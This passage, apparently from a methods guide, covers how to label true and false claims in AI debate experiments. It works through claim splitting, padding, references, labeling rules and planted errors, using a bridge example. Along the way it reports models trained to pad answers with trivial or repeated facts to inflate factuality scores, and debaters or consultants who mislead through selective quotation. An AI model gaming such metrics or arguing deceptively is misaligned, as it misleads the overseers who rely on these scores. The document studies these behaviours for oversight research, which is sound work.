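Doubling the number of true claims changes precision by nine points but doesn't change D. Splitting the false claims lowers D because some of the fragments are true and join the true group. Trivial claims raise D because nobody disputes them, which makes the debates seem better at separating true claims from false ones than they are. Researchers can test for these effects by splitting the claims in a sample of debates at two levels of detail and reporting D for both.

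### Claims that are too small or too large

Splitting also affects whether the labels are right. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compares splitters by how well a fact-checking model could then judge the original texts. The comparison uses macro-F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported texts.

| Splitter | Average claims per text | Macro-F1 |
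|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.92 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.33 | 69.8% |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained model | 8.14 | 71.8% |
| DyDecomp, which learns when to split | 1.66 | 65.9% |

The middle of the range did best on average, but the comparison doesn't isolate the number of claims. DyDecomp, for instance, used a larger language model to split texts and a different model to check them. The results also varied by dataset, and FActScore's prompt scored lower partly because of how the experiment combined labels. In the tests on short passages, a passage counted as supported only if all its claims were supported. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently, then a true sentence split into three claims passes 86% of the time, but one split into eleven passes only 57% of the time. A study of D avoids this penalty because it labels each claim separately.

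Other problems with small claims would carry over. Three members of Magomere and colleagues' team rated the splits without knowing which method produced them. In their ratings, FActScore's prompt captured the content well but scored close to zero on avoiding duplicates. It also produced claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". *Decomposition Dilemmas*, a 2025 study by Hu, Long and Wang, sorts splitting errors into types, including missing context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changes of meaning.

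Large claims can let false details pass, which is a more worrying error. In their error analysis, Magomere and colleagues found that their own splitter sometimes left a statement with several parts whole, and the checking model then marked it supported on evidence for only some of them. They give examples but no rate. A checker that made this mistake on A's unsplit sentence would find the closing date in the reference, miss the false repair cost and accept the sentence, which would then score 100% instead of 0%.

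DyDecomp's results on long answers from Microsoft Copilot are consistent with this. It recognized 93.7% of the supported answers but only 8.0% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues suggest that a search based on a large, mixed claim is less likely to find the evidence against its false part. For D, this could shrink the group of false claims and move the most cleverly packaged ones into the true group.

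One solution is to check the parts of a claim together, in context, but count them separately. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." VeriScore would keep this as one claim, so a wrong year would make the whole claim false. TriQua stores a core statement (France has a population of 64.5 million) with two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The checker receives the statement and its qualifiers together and marks which part is wrong.

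TriQuaScore = supported units ÷ all units

The program removes duplicates, then counts each core statement and each qualifier as one unit. A sentence with three units scores 2/3 if only the year is wrong.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested this on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that people had labeled for the FActScore study. With five different language models, their scores correlated with the human ones at 0.89 to 0.91, and the average error on a single biography was 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore. The advantage is small, and the test probably favors their method, because the human scores count atomic facts and should be closer to scores based on smaller units. The 2023 automatic FActScore came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT overall, but even with much newer models, the average error on a single biography is still about eight points.

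For debates, the qualifiers may be more useful than the score. If B had shown that the bridge closed in April, not March, an annotator using this format could record that B refuted the date but not the closure.

The claims also need checking against the debater's words because, as Huang points out, a splitter can turn a false statement into a true one. In his example, a text misstates when Lanny Flaherty was born, the splitter outputs the correct date, and the text gets credit for a fact it never stated. A splitter given the bridge reference could do the same by writing £2.1 million where A said £3 million.

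Huang proposes measuring three properties of the split before anyone uses the counts. Completeness is the probability, according to a language model trained for the task, that the claims together cover the original text. Correctness is the same as entailment in the Claimify tests. Semantic entropy measures variety. The program groups claims that overlap in meaning and computes:

entropy = −Σ p(C) × log p(C)

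where p(C) is the share of claims in group C. Three unrelated claims give 1.10, using natural logarithms. Adding a paraphrase of one of them lowers this to 1.04, and a splitter that returns the whole sentence as a single claim scores 0.

Huang's model for judging these properties reached 99.1% accuracy on his own test data, which came from the same artificial process as the training data. The best existing model reached 94.3% on the same test. On MultiNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, Huang's model scored 72.0% and the best existing model scored 94.0%. Huang's model would need to be tested again before anyone relied on it for debate speeches.

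### Padding with easy facts

A speaker who knows how the score works can raise it without becoming more accurate. Jiang and colleagues note that a biography of Joe Biden could repeat "Biden is a human" ten times and get perfect precision. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, to write obvious statements about people and another to repeat itself. The ordinary model's biographies scored 54.0% on FActScore, compared with 83.0% for the obvious ones and 78.0% for the repetitive ones.

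Their remedy, Core, filters the claims after splitting and before checking. It first gives each claim a weight for how informative it is. A person or a model writes a list of statements that are true of almost anything in the domain, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". The weight of a claim c is then:

w(c) = the smallest value of −log p(c | h) over all statements h in the list

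where p(c | h) is a model's estimate of how likely c is, given h. A claim that is 99% likely gets a weight of about 0.01, and one that is 1% likely gets about 4.6. Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight, on the condition that no claim in the set follows from another. It also requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the original text, since splitters make mistakes.

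With Core, scores for the obvious biographies fell to 36.2% and for the repetitive ones to 21.9%, while scores for the ordinary ones fell only slightly, to 49.6%. The most extreme case was GPT-2, a much weaker model, whose score on obvious biographies dropped from 82.2% to 0.7%. In another test, the researchers inserted errors into good biographies and added padding. With enough padding, the damaged versions scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did on the Core version.

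Core can also lower the scores of honest text. On medical answers scored with SAFE, it reduced the ordinary model's score from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues say that Core depends on the models that judge whether one claim follows from another, and that it may not stop every kind of manipulation.

In the bridge debate, Core should remove "The bridge closed", which follows from the claim with the date, and "There was a bridge", which is obvious. A's precision would then fall back from 80% to 67%. Core also has an optional setting that drops irrelevant sentences. If an annotator dropped irrelevant claims in the same way, the claim about the repair cost would also be removed, and A would score 100%. The debate would then contain no false claims and contribute nothing to the false side of D.

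A debate study can use the filter for obvious claims and duplicates if researchers write the list of obvious statements from the debate question before anyone reads the transcripts. If they built the list from statements that both debaters accepted, the filter would remove claims because they had survived the debate. Dropping duplicate rows also doesn't settle the separate statistical problem of how to count a claim that a debater repeats in several rounds.

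### Scoring the facts in a debate speech

*InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of score to debates between language models. It adapts SAFE to extract facts from each speech, search the web and label each fact true, false or unknown. A debater's factuality score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of extracted facts, both totaled over all rounds. This is precision again, and longer rounds count for more because they contain more facts.

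In the bridge debate, A's false claim and B's undecidable claim both stay in the denominator, so each debater scores 2/3. These scores don't show whether a debater's claim was false or undecidable, or which debater has the correct position.

The prompt for extracting facts makes this worse because it has the model break all the reasoning and arguments into facts, with no instruction to leave out opinions. One of the debate topics is whether to abolish speed limits, where a statement like "drivers deserve more freedom" may be counted as a fact. A debater who argues from values could then look less truthful than one who recites statistics.

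Three people with debating experience tested the system by rating both sides of 100 debates from 1 to 10. Of the six qualities the system scores, factuality had the lowest correlation with the human ratings, at 0.230, while the combined score reached 0.643. Wang and colleagues treat the low correlations of the separate qualities as a sign that each measures something distinct. But the factuality correlation alone doesn't rule out that the automatic fact checks were poor, or that the raters based their marks on how factual a speech sounded.

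Wang and colleagues also used the combined score to train debaters. One model's factuality rose from 0.467 to 0.727, though some of the gain came from letting the trained version search the web while debating. Rewarding factuality alone worked less well, with the model's factuality and logic scores averaging 0.615, slightly below the 0.643 of a version that had the same web access but skipped this stage of training. The factuality score doesn't exclude obvious facts, so a debater trained on it for long enough could learn to pad its arguments with them.

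Even a perfectly computed precision score would miss much of what makes a debater misleading, because it penalizes neither irrelevance nor omission. If A's figure for the repair cost had been right, it would have gone unpenalized despite being irrelevant. B could mention the flood and the cracked bearings, leave out that inspectors found the cracks before the flood, and still get a perfect score. The lying agent in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment would also have scored 100%, since every pixel it revealed was real.

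Precision also doesn't measure whether a conclusion follows from the facts. InspireDebate scores relevance and logic separately for this reason. For logic, a model translates each argument into formal symbols and checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. In the paper's worked example, the premises are that junk food causes health problems and that anything that causes health problems should be banned, and the conclusion is that junk food should be banned. The argument passes because the conclusion follows. An opponent ought to attack the sweeping second premise, but it is a value judgment that no web search can confirm.

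The score also gives equal weight to labels based on different kinds of evidence. When a search returns nothing, the prompt instructs the model to use what it learned in training, so some labels are based on web pages and others only on that training.

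## Labeling each claim against a reference

A truth label records how a claim compares with a reference, so changing the reference can change the label. A's claim that repairs cost £3 million is false against the text about the bridge, which gives £2.1 million. If an annotator instead searched the web and found an old news story with an early estimate of £3 million, the claim would look true. Researchers should therefore choose the reference before anyone starts labeling, and record the passage each label is based on.

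### What each kind of reference can settle

No single kind of reference covers everything a debater might say. The bridge debate shows where each would help.

| Reference | A claim it could settle | A claim it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A closed source text about the bridge | Repairs cost £3 million. | Floods often crack bearings. |
| A quotation check | The text contains the words "cracked bearings". | The flood cracked the bearings. |
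| A calculation | March is three months before June. | The bridge closed in March. |
| A published fact-check on the flood and the closure | The flood closed the bridge. | Repairs cost £3 million. |
| Web search | The river flooded in 2019. | Anything that public pages omit or dispute |
| An engineer's judgment | Floods often crack bearings. | Repairs cost £3 million. |

A closed text is the easiest reference to use because an annotator can read all of it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, that its human judges were unlikely to have read. The setup followed Michael and colleagues' experiment, with language models in place of human debaters. Human judges picked the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time when they saw only the question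 and the two answers. The figures for model judges were 76% and 48%.

Stories can leave things open, so Khan and colleagues filtered their questions. They kept a question only if every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered it correctly and rated it answerable and unambiguous, and if fewer than half of the annotators given only 45 seconds with the story had answered it correctly. Even so, 14% of the wrong verdicts in debates involved a correct answer that required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. The filter also applies only to the questions, and nobody can filter in advance what the debaters will say about a character's motives.

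A detective puzzle needs two references, the story and the author's solution. The story can settle who was in the house, but usually only the solution settles who is guilty. A page describing an invented world, such as a fictional country, is useful as a reference because no model can remember its facts from training. But a short page may give the size of an army without mentioning its morale, and a debater arguing about the army will soon make claims about morale that the page can't settle.

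Formal and executable checks are more exact but narrower. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine tasks, two of which have mechanical answer keys. For a set of school mathematics problems, they had a model write 32 short programs per problem and ran them all. The correct option in each debate was a program that gave the known answer, and the incorrect option was one that gave a different result. Running a program establishes its final number but not the truth of every statement about it, because two mistakes can cancel out and a debater can explain a working method wrongly.

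The other task, PrOntoQA, consists of artificial logic puzzles. Each puzzle states some premises, such as "Fae is a cat", and a chain of reasoning that follows from them. Kenton and colleagues made the incorrect option by swapping "is" and "is not" throughout the chain, so its statements were false by construction. An annotator can label each step by checking whether it follows from the premises, but a step labeled true may not be true of real cats.

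Experts can judge claims that no available document covers. One of the tasks used graduate-level science questions with explanations written by experts, and debaters could quote from the explanation of the correct answer. Such an explanation lets an annotator check steps in the reasoning as well as the final answer. But the expert wrote it to justify one answer, so it may not mention a side issue that the debaters raise, and the annotator would then have to ask an expert.

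Web search has the widest coverage of these references, and general-purpose checkers such as SAFE rely on it. It is also the least stable, since pages change, conflict and duplicate each other's content.

### What a verified quotation proves

In debates about a hidden text, much of the argument depends on quotations. When Khan and colleagues asked their human judges for feedback midway through the project, 81% of those who replied said they mostly relied on quotes when deciding.

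A simple program checks these quotes. A debater puts quotation tags around some words, and the program searches the story for the same string of words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marks the quote as verified if it finds a match and as unverified if it doesn't. It doesn't check anything outside the tags. Judges were instructed to trust only verified quotes, though model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

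A match proves only that the words appear in the text in that order. It doesn't show who said them, whether that person was right, or how the surrounding sentences affect their meaning. Suppose the text about the bridge contained the lines "Had the flood closed the bridge? It had not." Debater B could quote "the flood closed the bridge" and the program would verify the quote, even though it contradicts the text.

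A string match also doesn't show that the quotation supports the argument. Khan and colleagues print two candidate arguments that a model wrote for the position that a story's narrator doesn't see a man named Gorb as a hero. In one, the model quotes the narrator's curt "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." and presents it as a definitive lack of faith or admiration. In the other, it quotes "I wasn't buying it, even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually" and soon afterwards claims that the narrator nowhere expresses admiration. That quotation could well count as a kind of admiration. An annotator would have to read the whole story to check the word "nowhere", because a string match can't check it.

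The debater's interpretation of a quotation therefore needs its own row, and a person or a model has to check it against the story. A quote can also fail verification even though it is correct in substance, for example when a debater writes "bearing" where the text has "bearings".

A selection of accurate quotations can also mislead. Khan and colleagues found that consultants arguing alone for a wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided those that would disprove it. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge failed to draw out the key evidence. In a debate, an opponent can supply the missing passage, but the debater with the correct answer often didn't. That debater's poor choice of quotes contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates, and in 26% the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes at all.

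In a further test, debaters could use only quotes, only arguments, or both. A model judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues conclude that debaters on the wrong side benefit when they can use their own words. This suggests most false claims will be in the prose around the quotes, so a study that labeled only quotations would miss them.

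Small details of the setup may also affect which quotations models choose. When Kenton and colleagues adapted the tool, they had to rename the "quote" tag to "passage", because models asked for a quote tended to pick lines of dialogue instead of passages that supported their case.

### Published fact-checks cover the debated claim

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, took their questions from published fact-checks. They selected 121 claims about COVID-19 from Check-COVID, a dataset in which experts checked claims against scientific journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued over each claim, one saying it was true and the other that it was false. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. The researchers repeated the experiment with model judges on claims from Climate-Fever, a similar dataset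 about the climate. (They report 184 climate claims, 146 true and 37 false, which leaves one without a label.)

Check-COVID's published label shows which position is correct, but not whether the debaters' supporting claims are true. For example, one debated claim is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. A debater might support it with a filtration percentage, the size of a trial and a remark about how people wear masks, none of which the label covers. An annotator can't infer whether these supporting claims are true from whether the position is correct, since a debater can defend a true position with false evidence.

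Such supporting claims are probably common. Rahman and colleagues had two models identify the persuasion strategies in the debates, and both detected the use of conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of cases, more often than any other strategy.

An annotator can use the debaters' sources to check whether a debater cited them correctly, but needs to go back to the journal articles or other reliable evidence to check whether a claim is true. For each claim, the researchers collected 15 Google results and had GPT-4o expand the short search snippets into longer texts. They deliberately gave debaters both factual sources and misinformation, because people meet both online, so a debater could report a source faithfully and still say something false. GPT-4o might also have added details to the source texts, although the researchers say they took care to keep the summaries accurate.

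### Four labels and their rules

A debate study needs at least four labels.

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| True | The reference supports the whole claim, at the level of precision the speaker used. |
| False | The reference contradicts the claim or any part of it. |
| Undecidable | Evidence could settle the claim, but this reference neither supports nor contradicts it. |
| Not a factual claim | No evidence could settle it, because it is an opinion, a piece of advice or an appeal to the judge. |

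Wang and colleagues' fact-checking prompt requires "strong and reliable evidence" before a model marks a fact either true or false. Using the same standard for both labels is worth copying, since a labeler that needs less evidence for "false" than for "true" will mark claims false when it merely finds them doubtful. The fourth label is for opinions that the selection step failed to remove.

Some claims need further rules, which researchers should write down before they read the transcripts.

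If a claim seems partly true, the extractor has probably left two claims together, and the annotator should send it back to be split. Some claims lose their meaning when split. Such a claim is false if the reference contradicts any part of it, and undecidable if the reference contradicts no part but leaves at least one unsupported. Numbers need a rounding rule. A reasonable one accepts "£2 million" for £2.1 million, because the true figure rounds to the stated one, and rejects "£3 million".

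Claims can become outdated, so the annotator should label each one for the date it refers to, and treat a present-tense claim as referring to the date of the debate. "The bridge was closed in April 2019" and "The bridge is closed" can therefore have different labels. The text about the bridge doesn't include its reopening date, so the second claim is undecidable if the debate was held much later. Rahman and colleagues avoided this problem by removing debated claims that depend on time, such as case counts from a particular period. Their debaters could still cite old case counts as evidence.

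When a claim is true but misleading because of what it omits, the annotator should label it true and flag it as misleading in a separate column. B's claim that inspectors found cracked bearings is accurate, but it helps B's case because B leaves out that they found the cracks before the flood. If the annotator labeled it false, the same sentence would have a different label depending on whether A or B said it.

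A causal claim is labeled true only if the reference states the cause or reports evidence that could establish it, not just a sequence of events. It is labeled false if the reference rules the cause out. "The flood closed the bridge" is false because the bridge closed three months before the flood. "The flood kept the bridge closed" is undecidable because the reference gives neither a reopening date nor a reason for any delay. "The bridge closed because of the cracked bearings" is harder to label because the reference states only that the bridge closed *after* inspectors found the cracks. Most readers would take this to mean "because", but a strict annotator would call the claim undecidable, so the rules should specify which reading to use.

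### The bridge claims, labeled

Under these rules the six claims keep their original labels, for the reasons in the table.

| Claim | Speaker | Evidence in the reference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed in March 2019. | A | It closed in March 2019. | true |
| The bridge closed three months before the flood. | A | It closed in March, and the river flooded in June. | true |
| Repairs to the bridge cost £3 million. | A | Repairs cost £2.1 million. | false |
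| The river flooded in 2019. | B | The river flooded in June 2019. | true |
| Inspectors found cracked bearings in the bridge. | B | Inspectors found cracked bearings. | true |
| Floods often cause cracked bearings in bridges. | B | none | undecidable |

The second claim depends on the rule about precision. The text gives the months but not the days, so the actual gap could be from just over two months to almost four. A spoke in whole months, and the claim is true at that level of precision.

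The last claim is about bridges in general, and the reference covers one bridge and one flood. This bridge's bearings cracked before the flood, for some other reason, but that doesn't make the claim false, because "often" allows exceptions. Settling the claim would require a survey of bridges after floods, or an engineer who knows of one, and some agreement about how frequent "often" is.

Researchers could add an engineer's judgment as a second reference, but they would have to use it for every claim of this kind from either debater and record which labels depend on it. If they consulted the engineer only about suspicious-sounding claims, the dishonest side would probably get more scrutiny than the honest side.

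### Why "not found" is not "false"

A claim is false if evidence contradicts it. When a checker finds no evidence, the reference may just be too short or the search too poor. Suppose B adds that the council paid the repair bill without complaint. The reference text includes the size of the bill but no information about complaints. A checker that can answer only yes or no to "Does the text support this?" has to answer no, and a careless researcher would then label the claim false.

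Many existing tools merge these labels on purpose. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tried to remove unreliable claims from the answers of systems that search for documents before responding. Their checker labels each claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and they count only "supported" as a success. This makes sense for a system deciding what to show a user, because the user loses little if the system drops a true sentence that it couldn't verify.

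The same merger would distort an estimate of D. In the bridge debate, just relabeling B's general claim about floods as false would move D from −0.25 to +0.25.

A claim's absence from the reference is sometimes evidence that the claim is false. If a reference claims to list every bridge that closed in 2019, a bridge missing from the list probably stayed open. Similarly, for claims about the text itself, an annotator who has read a whole story and found no admiration in it can mark "the narrator expresses admiration" false. Absence should count only where the reference would have included the fact if it were true, and researchers should identify those cases in advance.

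### How automatic verifiers go wrong

Most researchers with thousands of claims will want a model to do much of the labeling, but the model can make mistakes before it processes the evidence.

A verifier needs two dates to check that the bridge closed three months before the flood, and they may be in different documents. Rehman and Yeh used a system designed for questions like this, which searches up to three times, keeps up to ten documents from each search, and uses what it has found to write the next query. The model that writes these queries is given at most five documents, cut to 1,200 characters each. If a useful name or date is in the part that was cut off, the next query can't include it, and the system may never find the second document. The verifier should then label the claim undecidable. If it guesses instead, the record will show a confident label with no sign that evidence was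 missing.

Finding a document on the right subject isn't enough either. Rehman and Yeh score each claim by how closely it resembles the retrieved documents:

R(c) = the largest value of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d) over all retrieved documents d

Here c is the claim, x is the question, and sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Negative products count as zero. A claim scores highly if some document resembles both the question and the claim. The false claim "Repairs cost £3 million" closely resembles a document stating that repairs cost £2.1 million. If that document's similarity were 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the claim, the claim would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and a claim with the correct figure would probably score only a little higher.

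Rehman and Yeh use this score to decide which claims to keep, not as a truth label, and they set the cutoff using claims that a model has already labeled. With a target of 95%, between 95.8% and 97.2% of answers had no unsupported claims left, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% before filtering. But the system kept only 4.4% to 31.1% of the claims, and an answer with no claims left counted as a success. A debate study that discarded this many claims would have very few left to compare.

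Evidence can also be out of date. A search might return the early estimate of the repair cost and miss the final bill, especially if more websites copied the estimate. Researchers can reduce this problem by saving a dated copy of each page they use. Otherwise, two annotators who check the same claim six months apart may disagree only because the web has changed.

The verifier's memory, meaning what the model learned in training, is another source of error. When a search returns nothing, the prompt used by Wang and colleagues lets the model answer "true" or "false" from memory, even though this is the clearest case of insufficient evidence. The answer may often be right, but no one can inspect the evidence behind it.

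A model can label claims from memory even when it has a reference. Kenton and colleagues point out that models have probably learned many of the facts behind BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and so depend less on the articles. Researchers can test for this by hiding the reference. The model judges in the science-fiction debates scored 48% without a transcript, which is about chance, so there was little sign that they had memorized the stories. A study could likewise run its verifier on the claims alone and measure how many labels are still correct. A high score would suggest that the verifier might not be using the reference, or that the wording of the claims reveals whether they are true.

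Memory is a particular concern when one model does several jobs. In the experiments by Rehman and Yeh, the same model wrote the answers, wrote the search queries, split the answers into claims and labeled the claims. If such a model has learned something false, it may state the falsehood and later label it true. A debate study can reduce this risk by using a verifier and debaters from different developers, though models trained on similar data may still share mistakes. A stronger safeguard is to require the verifier to quote the passage that supports each label, and to mark the claim undecidable if it can't find one.

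### When the answer key is unclear

Annotators usually assume the debate question's official answer is correct, but it can be ambiguous or wrong. Kenton and colleagues give some evidence of this in an appendix. They read 24 complete debate transcripts, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They chose only debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer.

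In 6 of the 12 TruthfulQA failures, the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the supposedly wrong answer won by reading the question in a way that made the answer defensible. Another question was impossible to judge without verified outside information. Of the other five failures, two came from poor debating by the honest side, two from an inattentive judge and one from a logical error by the judge.

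The analysis shows that some "wrong" verdicts may be reasonable answers to badly worded questions. But half of TruthfulQA isn't necessarily ambiguous, because the analysis covered only failures, and ambiguous questions are more likely than clear ones to end in failure. With only twelve cases, the share of failed TruthfulQA debates caused by ambiguity could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

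When labeling claims, an annotator may adopt the answer key's reading of the question without noticing the other one. Suppose the river had covered the bridge's deck in June. "Did the flood close the bridge?" could then mean "Did the flood cause the official closure?" or "Did the flood make the bridge impassable?" B's statement that no one could have crossed the bridge that week because of the water would be true, and on the second reading it would support the right answer. An annotator who assumed that B was wrong might look for a reason to mark the statement false. Hiding the official answer from annotators and having them label each claim under every reasonable reading helps prevent this. If a claim's label depends on the reading, the researchers should set the claim aside and count it separately.

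The PrOntoQA failures were much clearer. The judge made a logical error in 11 of the 12, and the honest side debated poorly in the other. Kenton and colleagues note that the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge had failed to act on it. They could be confident of this because the puzzle's premises determined which steps were valid.

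## Building debates with planted errors

To plant an error in a debate, researchers take a claim they have already checked, change it so that it is false, and put the false version into the debate. They then know which claim is false and where it is before anyone judges the debate. By contrast, an annotator who labels a finished debate has to find the evidence for each claim and may get some labels wrong.

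Planting also supplies more false claims, which are usually the smaller group and therefore limit the precision of D.

Planting errors also separates falsity from the features that usually accompany it. In an ordinary debate, false claims may be vaguer than true ones or concern more obscure facts, and either difference could affect whether a claim survives. If researchers write a true and a false version of the same claim and choose by coin toss which one a judge sees, the two versions differ in little except their truth.

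### Making a matched pair

The construction has six steps:

1. Start from a text in which someone has checked every claim against the reference.
2. Change one claim.
3. Check that the new claim is false and that it matters to the debate question.
4. Keep the unchanged text as a control, or twin.
5. Match the two versions in length, tone and precision.
6. Record the old words, the new words, their location, the evidence against the new claim, and any other claim the edit affects.

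Changing exactly one claim is hard when other claims depend on it. Suppose someone changes A's closing date from March to January but leaves "three months before the flood" alone. A judge who knows that the river flooded in June can see that the two statements conflict and catch the error without B's help. Changing the gap to five months removes the contradiction but creates a second false claim. The record should then list both false claims, because they come from one edit and will probably be caught or missed together.

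The third step has two parts because a false claim can be harmless. A's repair cost is wrong, but B gains little by disputing it. If the error goes unchallenged, that may only mean nobody thought it mattered.

Speeches with and without the planted error should otherwise match, because a judge might detect the edit instead of the falsehood. A model asked to rewrite a whole speech around an error may also make it longer or more confident. Replacing a few words introduces fewer of these differences.

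In a debate, the edit also has to come before the opponent's reply. If researchers change a speech after the debate has ended, the opponent will appear to have missed an error that wasn't there when they answered. Researchers should therefore split the debate into two versions at the edited speech and have the debaters write the remaining turns separately for each. Language models can give different replies to the same text, so each version needs several continuations. A debater may also withdraw the planted claim in a later turn, and researchers should record this separately from a refutation by the opponent.

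Researchers should plant errors on both sides. If they planted errors only in the speeches of the debater defending the wrong answer, a judge who simply favored the right answer would seem good at rejecting false claims.

### One error in the bridge debate

The original bridge debate can't serve as a control because it contains a false claim and an undecidable one. Researchers would first correct A's repair cost to £2.1 million and remove B's claim that floods often crack bearings. They could then prepare two versions of B's speech.

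| | Control | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
| B's speech | "The river flooded in June 2019, and inspectors found cracked bearings." | "The river flooded in January 2019, and inspectors found cracked bearings." |
| Claim under test | The river flooded in June 2019. | The river flooded in January 2019. |
| Evidence in the reference | The river flooded in June 2019. | The river flooded in June 2019. |
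| Truth label | true | false |
| Label of B's other claim | true | true |

The edit replaces one word. The new claim is consequential because a January flood could have cracked the bearings before the bridge closed in March. A has already said that the bridge closed three months before the flood, so the judge can see that the debaters disagree about the date. A then has a chance to show that B's date is wrong.

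The weakness of this pair is that the false sentence helps B's case much more than the true one, which does little for it, so falsity and usefulness change together. If the planted claim survives less often, this could be because A attacks useful claims harder. A second pair could change "three months before the flood" in A's speech to "six months before the flood", which is false and relevant but helps A hardly more than the truth does.

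### Planted and natural errors in FindTheFlaws

Among the tasks in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 debates, only the altered logic puzzles had the locations of their errors marked. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long answers and arguments in which experts checked the reasoning and described its errors. Researchers could use these texts as speeches or as material for debaters, although they are not debates themselves. Three of the datasets contain planted errors, and the errors in the other two occurred naturally.

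| Dataset | Material | Source of the errors | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Worked solutions in mathematics, science, engineering and finance | Planted: GPT-4 corrupted correct solutions, and the researchers checked the results | 95 questions |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Solutions to graduate-level science questions | Planted: GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them | 191 reliable questions |
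| Python650 | Short competition programs | Planted: GPT-4 added a bug to a correct program, and tests confirmed it | 648 programs, about half flawed |
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions | Natural | 319 questions, 222 rated reliable |
| CELS | Arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Natural, though half of the arguments defend a wrong answer by design | 452 arguments |

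Modified TheoremQA is the closest to a set of matched pairs. The researchers numbered the sentences of each expert solution, and GPT-4 introduced an error and reported its location. They started with 187 questions but kept only 95, because some originals contained mistakes or lacked enough detail to verify, and some planted errors were unreasonable. In four of the 95 solutions they kept, the corrupted calculation still gave the correct answer.

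The flawed solutions in GPQA Diamond Plus differ from the correct ones in more than one claim, because each argues for a different answer. Experts tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access, while keeping a clear first error. Python650 is also an imperfect source of controls, because its flawed and correct programs solve different problems and one group could be easier to judge. However, the researchers collected a correct program for every flawed one, so a debate study could restore the pairs. The dataset includes only bugs that GPT-4 failed to notice.

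Even the location of a planted error may be disputed. Recchia and colleagues gave a model both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to identify the first error. Its answer matched the dataset's label for 92.6% of the Modified TheoremQA solutions but only 73.8% of those in GPQA Diamond Plus. Some of the mismatches may be the model's mistakes. Still, a debate study should record every false claim that follows from an edit, since an opponent may attack a later one instead of the first.

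The natural errors in CELS show how much labeling uncertainty planted errors avoid. Two or three experts reviewed each of its 4,843 sentences, and in 890 of them (about 18%) only one reviewer saw a problem. The dataset calls these sentences ambiguous. CELS usefully resembles a debate in that each model argued for both answers to every question.

Results from the explanations that accompany the Python650 programs suggest that false reasoning may be harder to spot when it supports a correct conclusion. A human expert identified the same problem as the reference annotation 59.6% of the time when an explanation reached the wrong verdict on whether a program works, but 26.4% of the time when a flawed explanation reached the right verdict. The experts may sometimes have found different but genuine problems. A study that planted errors only on the dishonest side would miss this difference.

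### A false fact in a lawyer's argument

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested how a model acting as a judge handles a planted error when it also has the evidence against it. They used 120 US Supreme Court cases. The model read the facts of the case, the legal question and excerpts from both lawyers' arguments, then wrote a ruling. One lawyer's excerpt misstated a procedural fact, usually the lower court's decision, while the case record remained correct.

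For each case, another model proposed the false statement and the true one it replaced. A program checked that the false text appeared in the excerpt and that the files didn't reveal the real outcome. Each case had two versions, one with the error on the side that had won in reality and one with it on the side that had lost. Eight models judged both versions under two prompts, producing 3,832 rulings.

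| How the ruling treated the planted error | Rulings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted it as fact | 111 | 2.9% |
| Named it and corrected it | 634 | 16.5% |
| Stated the true fact without mentioning the error | 2,988 | 78.0% |
| Did not address the fact | 99 | 2.6% |

Judges avoided adopting the error in 97.1% of rulings but explicitly corrected it in only 16.5%, so how well they appear to handle false claims depends heavily on the survival rule. The second prompt listed the judge's duties, including weighing arguments against the record. It raised the correction rate from 9% to 25% but left adoption at about 3%. Claude Opus 5 corrected the error in 53% of its rulings without the list and 84% with it, while the rates for two of the other models hardly changed.

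The adoption rate was low partly because of the task. Under both prompts, the judge had to begin with the procedural history, including the lower court's decision, and about 90% of the planted errors concerned that decision or the case's procedural position. A judge could copy the correct fact from the record without comparing it with the lawyer's version. The models may also have memorized these famous cases during training. A debate judge who can't see the reference wouldn't have the record and, in most cases, wouldn't have memorized the facts.

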